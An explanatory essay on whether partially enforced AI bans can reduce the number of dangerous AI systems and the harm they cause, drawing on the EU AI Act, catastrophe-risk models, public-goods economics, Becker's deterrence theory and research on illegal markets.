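# Can regulation reduce the prevalence of dangerous AI systems without eliminating them? Arguments on partial enforcement of AI bans

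## What would it mean for an AI ban to work only in part?

A ban on an AI system is a law or treaty that forbids people to build, sell, keep or use it. The European Union has had one since February 2025, when the list of prohibited practices in its Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) began to apply. Some politicians want to go much further. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that two members of the US Congress proposed in September 2026 to outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most domains.

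Somebody will break any AI ban. A developer can move abroad, a user can run a copy at home, and a government can start a covert project to build what the law or treaty forbids. Some critics consider this a nearly decisive objection, because a ban that reckless actors can evade restrains only careful ones. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, made an argument of this sort against the American bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) wrote that a permanent ban by one country alone would leave the United States behind and leave room for authoritarians to "play games with the rules". However, he thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary.

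The usual reply is that other laws aren't expected to prevent every violation. Countries keep their laws against burglary and tax fraud although people commit both every day, and they judge those laws by how much more of each there would be without them. Advocates of an AI ban rely on this reasoning, but only up to a point. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that some governments might press on regardless, and they want monitoring that makes evasion "difficult and costly". The comparison with ordinary crime is limited because a country can survive some burglaries, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect a single superintelligence to kill everyone, whoever builds it. They therefore also want very strict enforcement.

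This dispute mixes two questions. The first is how much an imperfectly enforced ban reduces the number of dangerous systems, or the number of people who can use them. The second is how much that reduction lowers harm. Answering the first requires some definitions.

### Prevalence, delay and leakage

The prevalence of dangerous AI systems can be measured in at least three ways: how many systems exist, how many actors (people, firms or governments) can use one, and how often they do. A ban can reduce one of these without reducing the others. Suppose a law closes nine of the ten websites that offer a forbidden AI service, and every customer moves to the tenth. The number of systems falls by 90%, but people use them as often as before. Economists call this displacement, which means that users or makers of a banned thing switch to another supplier, place or product instead of stopping. Or suppose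 a company puts its only model behind an identity check. The number of systems stays at one, while the number of actors with access may drop from millions to hundreds. Anyone who reports that a ban worked or failed should therefore state which measure they used.

Prevalence under a ban should also be compared with what it would have been without the ban, not with the previous year's level. AI spreads quickly, so prevalence can rise every year even under a ban that substantially reduces it. Suppose 100 actors have some capability today and, without a ban, the number would double each year, to 800 after three years. A ban that holds the number at half of that path leaves 400 actors in the third year. This is a 50% reduction and also a one-year delay, because without the ban the number would have reached 400 a year earlier. More generally, if the number doubles every T years, a ban that divides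 it by k at every date delays the spread by T × log₂(k) years. With yearly doubling, a 90% cut is equivalent to a delay of about three years and four months.

While the number of dangerous AI systems is growing exponentially, reducing it is equivalent to delaying its growth. The two effects differ once growth levels off. A ban has only delayed the spread of a capability if everyone who wants it eventually gets it, but the reduction lasts if some people never do. Elimination is a stricter standard than either, since it requires the number of dangerous systems to fall to zero and stay there.

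A ban is partially enforced when authorities apply it but some violations go undetected or unpunished. Leakage is the share of the banned thing, or of its key inputs, that escapes enforcement. Prevalence can't be inferred from leakage alone, because a high rate of leakage can go with a large fall in prevalence. If 900 of 1,000 importers give up because of a ban, and customs officers catch half of the goods that the other 100 try to smuggle, leakage is 50% but only about a twentieth of the old volume gets through. Low leakage can also go with high prevalence. If one in a hundred attempts to steal a file succeeds, leakage is 1%, but the file may still spread widely if anyone can copy it.

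### Why a released model cannot be recalled

That last case matters because the core of an AI model is a file. A modern model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. To train it, developers feed it huge amounts of text, images or other data, measure the error in its predictions and repeatedly adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error. A shorter stage, called post-training, then shapes the model's behaviour, for example by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. Running the finished model to answer a question is called inference. All of these stages use compute, the processing power of chips, which people measure in arithmetic operations or in number of chips.

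A government can restrict different things at each stage of an AI system's life. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, distinguish the capacities to restrict training, post-training and inference. They point out that if a dangerous model already exists, limits on training matter less and authorities have to control how people run it. They regard compute as the main point of intervention, partly because only a few dozen advanced factories make the chips. These factories are chokepoints, meaning suppliers that most violators depend on and that the law can reach.

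How easily a government can undo a mistake depends on where the model's weights are. The company behind a hosted model keeps the weights on servers it controls, so it can log requests, refuse some of them, close accounts, retrain the model or switch it off, and a regulator can order it to do any of these things. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own hardware where the developer can't see what they do with it, and train it further until it no longer refuses anything. Deleting the original doesn't affect the copies. The same problem arises if someone steals a hosted model's weights and posts them online.

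Barnett and colleagues graded tools for limiting the spread and misuse of AI models by technical readiness. Restricting the release of open models and limiting access to approved users face no technological hurdle. Securing weights against theft still needs significant work. No working prototypes exist of models that run only on particular hardware or that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes. A government could therefore already forbid a release, but it has no good technical means of reversing one. After a leak, hardware requirements offer some protection, since running a very large model takes more chips than most people own. That protection weakens as developers find ways to get the same performance from less hardware.

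EU lawmakers have already had to account for this difference. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added AI tools for fake nude images to the EU's prohibited practices, suggest that a provider with continuing control of its system, for example through a web interface, could monitor and report misuse. When users get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the recitals mention open-source releases by name. They also count safeguards as adequate if these "prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden output, so the legal standard there is partial success.

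### Bans on uses, on access and on creation

People who argue about "AI bans" often have different prohibitions in mind, and partial success looks different for each.

A use ban forbids a practice or a product. The leading example is Article 5 of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), it prohibits placing certain systems on the EU market, putting them into service or using them for kinds of manipulation, exploitation, social control or surveillance that inherently violate fundamental rights. The site artificialintelligenceact.eu lists examples, including systems that scrape facial images from the internet or security cameras and systems that infer the emotions of workers or students, with some exceptions for law enforcement. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is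 higher. Article 5 does not forbid the underlying technology, so software that reads faces remains lawful for many other purposes.

The natural way to measure a use ban's success is to count the uses, or the people subjected to them. If half of the employers who would have bought emotion-reading software go without it, their workers avoid it whatever the other employers do. The ban is also fairly easy to enforce against obvious violators, since a company that sells to European employers has customers, invoices and revenue in Europe.

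An access ban allows a dangerous capability to exist but limits it to a few actors. When the aim is to keep new actors from acquiring it, the policy is called nonproliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear weapons policy. The tools include secure storage of weights, vetting of users, limits on open release and export controls on chips. The measures of success are how many actors have the capability and when outsiders catch up. Partial success could mean that a few dozen vetted organisations and a few thieves have a capability that would otherwise be open to anyone with an internet connection, or that the public gets it three years later. This kind of success is more fragile than success against a practice, because the number of actors may stay low for years and then jump within days if weights that ordinary hardware can run are leaked once.

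A creation ban forbids anyone to make a whole class of system. The American superintelligence bill, for instance, would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a covered system, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical account. A creation ban's success is measured by how many such systems exist, and the first matters most, but a ban can also succeed in part by delaying that first system. Several of the plans that Barnett and colleagues review aim at delay from the start. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 proposal, would use licences and compute thresholds to prevent superintelligence for two decades, and Barnett and colleagues think that a global stop to the production of new AI chips might delay dangerous AI by decades if it came soon enough. A ban that a covert project eventually defeats may therefore still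 have achieved much of its purpose, provided the project was slower than an open one would have been and other people used the time well.

### What existing prohibitions provide for

The broadest evidence on how much enforcement lawmakers write into AI prohibitions comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). General-purpose AI means models that can do a wide range of tasks, such as those behind chatbots. "Middle powers" are jurisdictions that influence how people deploy and regulate AI but host no developer of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. The sample consists of the EU and nineteen countries, including Australia, Brazil, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom.

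Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They used only primary legal texts and had experts check the results for each jurisdiction. They looked for provisions on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and their monitoring, and incident reporting. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. They found 101 legal and policy documents containing 382 provisions, 22% of which are in binding law.

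Five of the nine bodies classed as dedicated AI regulators in the dataset have no enforcement powers: the UK's AI Security Institute and its counterparts in Canada, Germany, India and Australia. That figure overstates the problem, because governments set up these institutes to test models, and older bodies generally hold the power to punish. Across all 144 ministries, regulators and other institutions in the dataset, 48% hold enforcement powers. The more serious problem is that people with the skill to find a dangerous capability can rarely do anything about it. Of the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body, only the EU has one that can act on its findings, the European AI Office.

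Schwab and colleagues counted 127 prohibitions on general-purpose AI, and 56% of them make no provision for detecting a breach. Those that do usually rely on the regulated party to monitor itself or leave the monitor unnamed. Only 14% of this group, or roughly eight prohibitions, identify an outside monitor. Absolute bans, the strictest kind, are the most likely to lack any means of detection, with 27 of the 39 naming none.

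The absolute bans do not assign anyone to monitor compliance, which Schwab and colleagues attribute partly to criminal laws that, like burglary statutes, rely on complaints and ordinary policing. This can work where there is a victim to complain, but it is poorly suited to a capability inside a model, which may harm nobody until someone uses it and which only testing would reveal beforehand. Existing law mostly avoids this problem by regulating something other than capabilities. Ninety of the prohibitions concern a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Only one covers help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, none covers offensive hacking capability, and none specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect. These jurisdictions therefore provide a fair amount of law to study on use bans, but very little on the other kinds.

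The dataset leaves out the United States, China and all military and national security law, and its jurisdictions are not a random sample. It also records what the texts require, not what happens in practice, which can be stricter or looser. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey", although Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI. In the EU, enforcement has lagged behind the text. Most of the EU's prohibitions provide for detection, but Article 5 applied for eighteen months before the rules on enforcing it took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), national authorities have to police most AI systems within their borders. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission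 their contact point for market surveillance, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by the Chinese business journalist 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

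## When does having fewer dangerous systems mean less harm?

If a law enforced as patchily as Article 5 still cut the prevalence of some dangerous AI system by 90%, harm might fall by 90% or hardly at all, depending on how the system causes it. Some harms add up because each use has a new victim. Some catastrophes need only one careless or malicious actor among the many who could cause them. Other dangers depend on how capable the world's most capable system is, and the number of weaker systems has little effect.

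### Harms that add up

An AI tool that makes fake nudes does harm each time someone uses it on a victim's photo, so the relevant measure of prevalence is the number of uses. If people use the tool n times and each use does harm h on average, the total harm is h × n, and a ban that prevents 30% of uses prevents about 30% of the harm.

Harm falls in proportion to use only if the uses that stop are about as harmful as the ones that continue. If casual users give up while people who run harassment campaigns carry on, the average harm per use (h) rises as the number of uses (n) falls, and the ban prevents a smaller share of the harm than of the uses.

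Small harms can also accumulate until they cross a threshold. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a much worse version of global warming, in which many actors each do slight damage that together devastates civilisation. Even there he considers it tolerable if a few polluters "slip through the cracks", because dangerous emissions take time to build up and governments can penalise polluters afterwards. Whether a partial ban prevents the disaster depends on how much pollution it stops. If the world can absorb 100 units a year and would otherwise receive 120, a ban that stops a fifth of the pollution is enough, but one that stops a tenth is not.

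### Catastrophes that need only one actor

Now imagine N actors with access to an AI system that could help any one of them cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. Prevalence here means the number of actors. If each has a probability p of causing the catastrophe in a given year, by intent or by accident, each gets through the year without doing so with probability 1 − p. If they act independently, all of them get through it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is therefore

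P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With 1,000 actors and p = 0.1%, the yearly risk is 63%. A ban that cuts the number of actors to 100 lowers it to 9.5%. This is a large improvement in any single year, but the risk accumulates. Over y years the exponent becomes N × y, so 100 actors over ten years carry the same 63% risk as 1,000 actors over one year.

John Sotos, a physician and officer in the California National Guard, used this model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) to estimate how long a civilisation would survive once many people could end it with engineered microbes. He showed that the median time until the catastrophe is about 0.7 / (N × p) years when p is small, so cutting the number of actors tenfold makes that time ten times as long. In the example above, it rises from about eight months to about seven years.

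How much this helps depends on p, as the yearly risks for three values show.

| Yearly chance per actor (p) | Risk with 1,000 actors | Risk with 100 actors | Risk with 10 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1.0% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 5% | over 99.9% | 99.4% | 40% |

With p = 5%, cutting the number of actors from 1,000 to 100 leaves the yearly risk above 99%. The median wait grows tenfold, but only from five days to seven weeks, and hardly anyone could prepare a defence in that time. Cutting the number further to ten lowers the yearly risk to 40%. So when p is high, removing the first 900 actors reduces the yearly risk far less than removing the next 90. When p is very low, the risk falls almost in proportion to the number of actors, as it does with harms that add up.

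The product N × p is roughly the number of catastrophes to expect per year if the first did not rule out others. A partial ban greatly reduces the yearly risk if it brings this product well below one. Nobody has measured p for an AI-enabled catastrophe of this kind, so the values in the table are only illustrations.

The formula also assumes that the actors' chances of causing a disaster are independent, which may not be true with AI. If 1,000 companies run copies of one model with a hidden fault that would cause a disaster wherever it appeared, shutting down 900 of the copies leaves the risk almost unchanged.

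### What the extra time is worth

If N and p never change, a partial ban only postpones the catastrophe. With 100 actors and p = 0.1%, the risk over fifty years is 99%. Bertrand Russell had this worry about nuclear weapons in 1945. In a speech that EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* partly quotes, he argued that making war rare would not be enough and that the world had to abolish great wars.

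Having fewer actors can prevent a catastrophe, rather than only delay it, if p, each actor's yearly chance of causing one, falls in the meantime. This could happen because governments stockpile vaccines or companies learn to screen orders for dangerous DNA. Suppose p starts at 0.1% and falls by a fifth every year. With 100 actors, the risk over the first ten years is then 36%, compared with 63% if p stayed constant, and the risk over all future years is only about 39%. With 1,000 actors, the risk over all future years is over 99%. Cutting the number of actors from 1,000 to 100 would therefore prevent the catastrophe in most cases.

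Whether p would fall like this is a major point of disagreement. Sotos doubts that it would in biology, because he thinks defence generally lags behind attack, each new kind of attack may require its own defence, and a remedy is useless until someone has tested it, made perhaps billions of doses and distributed them. Bostrom is somewhat more hopeful. He argues that it helps to develop protective technologies before the destructive ones they protect against, even if someone will eventually develop every destructive one. He also expects some dangerous technologies to be hard to use at first. If only the staff of a certain type of laboratory can use one, screening job applicants could lower the risk for a few years and leave time for other measures.

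The number of actors may also grow during the delay, which makes the cut less valuable. If N doubles every year with or without the ban, the same tenfold cut raises the median time until catastrophe from about seven months to about two and a half years, rather than seven years. By then, the number of actors with access has grown from 100 to more than 500.

### Actors who differ, and risks nobody knows

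Real actors are not equally dangerous. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) allows for this by counting an actor with three times the usual p as three actors. The approximation works as long as nobody's p is above roughly 10%, and it means that the overall risk depends on the sum of the individual chances. The number of actors is a good guide to that sum only if their chances are fairly similar.

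In Sotos's own example, the number of actors is a poor guide to the risk. He supposes that a civilisation-ending plague would cost a billion dollars, which 2,755 people and families could afford at the time. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating one, the median time until the catastrophe would be 251 years. If one of them had a 15% chance instead, the median would be 4.2 years. A ban that stopped the other 2,754 would then reduce the number of actors by more than 99.9% but add less than a month to the median, while a ban that stopped only the dangerous one would restore almost the full 251 years.

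If a ban restrains only careful actors, as some critics complain, it removes many small chances of harm and leaves a few large ones. Risk would then fall by a smaller proportion than the number of actors, though how much smaller depends on whom the law deters.

Uncertainty about a p that all actors share can also make a ban less effective. Suppose an expert thinks p is equally likely to be 0.001% or 5%. With 1,000 actors, the expert's estimate of the yearly risk is 50.5%. A ban that cuts the number of actors to 100 lowers the estimate only to 49.8%. The ban makes little difference because disaster within the year is unlikely if p is 0.001%, even with 1,000 actors, and almost certain if p is 5%, even with 100.

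Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about extreme technologies. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at preventive policing and global governance. In his best-known scenario, "easy nukes", anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Most people wouldn't, but Bostrom expects any large population to include some who would, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. He calls those who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

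For technologies that let one such person destroy everything, he writes that reducing the number of these people would do "nothing" to prevent devastation unless it fell to zero. For the whole class of technologies that give individuals this sort of power, he estimates that halving the number would cut the risk by perhaps 5% or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause devastation. Suppose the required number is equally likely to fall in any of the five tenfold bands between one and 100,000. Halving the actual number helps only if the required number lies between the old figure and the new one. That stretch is about 0.3 of one band, so the chance is about 6%. A tenfold cut spans one whole band, so the chance is 20%.

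Bostrom's estimate is about changing people's motives, but it also applies to a ban on access, because a ban also reduces the number of people who have both the motive and the means. If the ban stops destructive people at the same rate as everyone else, a 90% cut in access leaves a tenth as many of them with the means, and the estimated benefit is again around 20%. That would be valuable protection against the end of civilisation, though much smaller than the 90% cut in access.

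His claim that such a reduction would do nothing seems too strong when each person who tries to cause a disaster needs years to succeed and many fail. Even if one determined person with access is enough, having fewer of them still delays the disaster. The claim holds for a technology that works almost at once for anyone who tries it.

Bostrom leaves open whether the world is vulnerable in his sense. The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical. In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and he warns against basing policy on very unlikely but extreme scenarios. If Hanson is right, the small-p rows of the table are more realistic, and partial enforcement looks considerably better in those rows.

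### Mistakes by well-meaning actors

The same formula applies to people who mean well but misjudge what will do good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members can each take some step, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, without the others' consent. Each member estimates the step's value to the world and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, it will happen if even one member mistakenly estimates its value as positive. In the formula, p is now the chance that a given member makes this mistake.

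In their numerical example, the true value of the step is −1, and the members' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. If ten companies were each considering whether to release the weights of a dangerous model, the most optimistic of them would in effect decide for everyone.

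This gives a reason for limiting how many actors can take a decision, even if none of them is malicious. But the limit also prevents some good steps. If the true value were +1 instead, at least one of four independent actors would almost certainly take the step (99.9%), while a single actor would do so 84% of the time. Going from four actors to one therefore prevents about 34 of every 100 possible harmful steps and about 16 of every 100 possible good ones. This is a net benefit if harmful and beneficial steps are equally common and equally large, which they may not be. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that unilateral action has historically done more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the record may look that way, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues with access presumably would not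 have. They suspect that people remember the successes better.

Law is one of their remedies, because it can give the decision to a legislature or a regulator. They point out that national laws recreate the problem between countries, because the government with the most favourable view of the step will permit it. National laws are still some progress if they leave the decision to a dozen governments instead of hundreds of companies.

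They also describe the reverse problem, in which any one member of a group can block something useful, as with a treaty that takes effect only when every signatory has ratified it. An AI ban that required unanimous agreement might never start, because one government that was too pessimistic about the ban could block it.

### Dangers that depend on the leading system

Some dangers depend mainly on what the most capable AI system can do. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, for instance, the number of weaker systems makes no difference once the first superintelligence exists.

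Suppose ten developers' best models have capability levels from 1 to 10, and models become dangerous at level 8. A ban that stops the seven weakest developers reduces the number of developers by 70% but doesn't reduce the danger. Stopping the three strongest reduces the number by only 30%, but it removes the danger until one of the other seven reaches level 8. If that takes four years, the ban has to cover those developers too by then. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that how well international coordination works depends partly on whether it covers the actors and activities relevant to the hazard. In this case, that means the leading projects, including any secret ones.

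Partial reductions may help more when there are few dangerous actors. Bostrom notes that when only a handful of states can do enormous damage, making even some of them more peaceful could be very useful, and that this is difficult but easier than changing the minds of nearly all the destructive individuals in the world.

Economists have studied similar patterns in public goods, such as flood defences, which benefit everyone, including people who don't contribute. They usually assume that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines the amount for everybody, and under the best-shot rule, the largest does. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the three rules with a city's defences. Safety may depend on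 the total effort put into a wall, on the height of its lowest point, or, if there are several walls, on the highest one.

Restraint in making fake nudes works as a sum, since each person who refrains reduces the total harm. Where any one of many actors could cause a catastrophe, restraint is close to a weakest-link good, because one careless actor can undo everyone else's care. The capability of the leading AI system follows the best-shot rule, since the strongest project determines it. Holding that capability down requires restraint from every project that could reach the dangerous level, so restraint among those projects is also a weakest-link good.

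Weakest-link and best-shot rules create different incentives. Hirshleifer found that people under-provide weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, because each contributor can veto the result and so can't leave the work to others. He also found that people under-provide best-shot goods more than ordinary ones. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reported experiments that strongly confirmed these predictions. So a developer that believes its own restraint is decisive has a fairly good reason to hold back.

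However, that reason disappears if the developer expects a rival to go ahead anyway. Varian shows that under the weakest-link rule, each agent will match the others' effort up to some limit but gains nothing by exceeding it, so everyone may settle on a high level of care or on none. He also finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as the number of agents grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds care very burdensome. This supports bans that shrink the group, even if they can't eliminate it. But because agents match each other's effort, one conspicuous violator could lead the remaining developers to race.

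Some defences are best-shot goods: a single laboratory's vaccine or a single company's software fix can protect the whole world. People under-provide this type of good most, so governments can't assume that p will fall by itself during the delay a ban creates, and they may have to pay for the research that lowers it. A ban that stopped the most capable defensive projects along with the dangerous ones could even slow the fall in p.

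Most real cases lie between these extremes. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) analyses "weaker-link" and "better-shot" situations, in which the lowest or highest contribution counts for more than the others but does not determine the outcome alone. AI hacking may be like this, if the best model finds the most serious security flaws and thousands of people with weaker models exploit the rest. In that case, a ban that missed the best model would still prevent some of the harm.

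### Comparing a real ban with a perfect one

The argument that a ban on dangerous AI is useless because it can't be perfect resembles a mistake that the economist Harold Demsetz criticised in 1969. He described a "nirvana approach" to policy, which compares an existing arrangement with an ideal one and concludes that the existing one is inefficient if the two differ (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint*, 2021). He preferred to compare the real alternatives with each other. An ideal can still serve as a standard for judging them.

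The objection to AI bans compares an imperfect ban with a perfect one, which is an example of what Demsetz called the nirvana approach. Lawmakers can choose an imperfect ban, no ban, or another imperfect measure such as licensing. Knowing that the first falls short of a perfect ban doesn't tell them which of the three is best.

Advocates of bans can make the same mistake. Demsetz was criticising Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that free markets might produce too little innovation. According to Econlib's *Biography of Harold Demsetz*, Arrow then assumed that government intervention would bring the economy closer to the optimum, and Demsetz replied that Arrow had not shown this for actual governments. Similarly, someone who shows that unregulated AI is dangerous, and then assumes that inspectors would enforce a ban competently everywhere, has not shown that an actual ban would reduce the danger.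 The mistake is easy to make, and Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, accuses Demsetz of making it himself in a paper on property rights two years before he criticised Arrow.

When harm adds up with each use, a ban doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. A ban that stops 40% of the uses of a harmful tool spares roughly 40% of the victims. It may still be a bad law if enforcement is very expensive or the tool has valuable uses, but a critic would have to show that these drawbacks outweigh the benefit.

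For catastrophes that a single actor can cause, how much a partial ban reduces harm depends on how many actors remain and how dangerous they are. The argument that a ban is pointless if some actors remain fails when the ban lowers the yearly risk from 63% to 9.5%, particularly if p, each actor's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, is falling. The argument is strong when the ban leaves 100 actors with a 5% chance each, because the outcome is then almost the same as with no ban. A critic who argues this way has made the comparison that Demsetz asked for, and the ban's advocate has to answer with evidence that p is lower, that the ban would leave far fewer actors, or that a few weeks' delay would be enough to justify the ban.

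The argument that an imperfect ban does little good is strongest when the danger depends on the most capable system and the ban misses the projects that could build it. A treaty that 190 countries sign and obey accomplishes little against such a danger if the one country with a project near the threshold stays out. But a treaty among three countries could work for years if they hosted every project capable of crossing the threshold, even if thousands of people elsewhere were doing what it prohibits with weaker models.

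## How can a law that some people evade still lower the numbers?

A ban can reduce the number of people who build or use a dangerous AI system even if the authorities catch few violators. Some people obey because they fear punishment. Others never face the choice, because an investor or supplier has withdrawn, or because the product has become too expensive or hard to find.

### Deterrence when punishment is uncertain

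The standard model of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker, who first published it in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that article, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect it to leave them better off than other uses of their time and money. Let q be the chance of punishment, F the penalty and G the gain. The threat deters a violator who cares only about the average result if

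q × F > G

The fixed maximum fine for breaking the EU's AI prohibitions is €35 million. If a firm expects to gain €10 million by selling a forbidden system and the chance of punishment is 20%, the expected fine is €7 million and the firm goes ahead. At 30%, the expected fine is €10.5 million and the firm obeys. The threshold is 10/35, or about 29%, assuming the firm keeps its gain even when the regulator catches it. If the regulator also took back the €10 million, the threshold would fall to 10/45, or about 22%, so a 20% chance would still be slightly too low to deter the firm.

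Partial enforcement produces a partial reduction because firms differ in how much they stand to gain from breaking the law. Imagine 100 firms whose possible gains range evenly from zero to €20 million. A 20% chance of punishment deters the 35 or so that would gain less than €7 million, and a 30% chance deters about 52. A regulator that would miss seven violators in ten can therefore still halve their number, though the firms that continue are those with the most to gain.

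Becker asked how many offences "should be permitted", so he did not regard the remaining ones as a failure. He weighed the harm that offences do against the cost of police, courts and punishment. When harm accumulates over many violations, the best level of enforcement usually still leaves some. If a single violation could kill millions of people, it is worth spending far more on enforcement by the same calculation.

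In the formula, doubling the penalty works as well as doubling the chance of punishment, and it needs no extra inspectors. Becker showed that if offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be a tiny chance of an enormous penalty. But a start-up with €5 million in assets can't pay €35 million, so raising the fine further makes no difference to it. Offenders also seem to respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size. In Becker's model, this means that they like risk and would prefer a 10% chance of losing €70 million to a 20% chance of losing €35 million, even though the average loss is the same.

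In *Deterrence*, Nagin reviewed the evidence on crime and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Two studies of young Americans found no convincing drop in offending at the age when adult courts take over and penalties jump. California's "three strikes" law, which threatens repeat offenders with 25 years or more in prison, did lower arrest rates by about 20% among people with two strikes, though probably at a cost far above the benefit. By contrast, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail gave people a powerful reason to pay overdue fines. In a randomised experiment, roughly doubling police patrols at high-crime places reduced calls about crime there by 6% to 13%. One explanation Nagin gives is that an arrest can damage people's reputation and social standing, whatever the sentence. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*,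 also ranks likelihood first, followed by speed and then severity.

Nagin also points out that the chance of punishment is the product of several chances. If a regulator has a 60% chance of noticing a violation, a 70% chance of then opening a case and a 70% chance of winning it, the overall chance is only 29%. This would barely deter the firm in the example. More than half of the AI prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues counted make no provision for the first stage, detecting a breach.

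### Does deterrence work on companies?

Most of Nagin's evidence concerns street crime, and companies may react differently. In one of his examples, robbery rose sharply after German occupiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, but fraud changed less.

The direct evidence on companies is discouraging. *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a page on CrimeSolutions, the US Department of Justice website that rates crime policies, rates legal deterrence of corporate crime as ineffective. The page draws on a 2014 review that pooled five studies of laws, 18 of regulatory policies and 10 of punitive sanctions, and found that none of the three had a significant effect on company offending. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016), a later analysis of 58 studies that shares an author with the review, was more favourable. It found that regulatory policy alone deterred companies inconsistently,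 while combinations of measures had a consistent effect.

The null results come from cross-sectional studies, which compare different companies or places instead of following them over time, so they don't prove that companies ignore the law. Regulators are often strictest where offending is worst, which can hide a real effect. Nagin makes a similar criticism of early research on prisons. Still, these reviews give little reason to expect much from a large fine alone. There is better support for regular inspections combined with advice and a credible penalty.

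Firms also weigh the cost of obeying. O’Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, predict that AI systems will cheaply do much of the work of compliance, such as testing models, compiling reports and watching for incidents. They propose rules that take effect only once AI can do this. If they are right, more firms would probably obey the testing and reporting duties that accompany a ban, especially small firms, which find such costs harder to bear. Automation would help less with the ban itself, because the main cost of obeying it is lost business.

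### What illegality does to a market

A ban first drives out law-abiding firms and their money. The illegal businesses that remain tend to stay small and short-lived, as the economist Peter Reuter argued in the National Institute of Justice's *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (1985), an essay that grew out of research on illegal gambling and loansharking in New York. An illegal business can't show a lender audited accounts. If it fails to pay, the lender can't go to court to seize its assets, and may lose everything if the owner goes to prison. The owner also can't advertise, and has to keep the staff small and tell them little because any of them might talk to the police.

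These handicaps would be severe for a company trying to train a frontier model, because it needs large outside investment, thousands of chips and specialists who know what they are building. They matter much less to someone running a downloaded model at home. A government can largely avoid them, since it can fund a covert project itself and punish staff who reveal it.

Governments can also put pressure on chokepoints. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold third parties liable for misconduct they could have prevented. Accountants, for example, can sometimes prevent a client's fraud. On the internet, payment companies are often in this position. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, in *Priceless*, examined payment networks as a weak point of businesses that sell counterfeit software or advertise Viagra through spam, which can't survive without paying customers.

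vDOS was a service that knocked websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, studied two years of records from its leaked customer database, covering a period in which researchers and police disrupted such services' access to PayPal. vDOS switched to Bitcoin, but customers who had paid by regulated methods were unlikely to follow, so a fairly small inconvenience was apparently enough to lose them. The records cover only one service, however, so they can't show how many of these customers found another that still accepted PayPal. An AI ban could put similar pressure on app stores or cloud providers.

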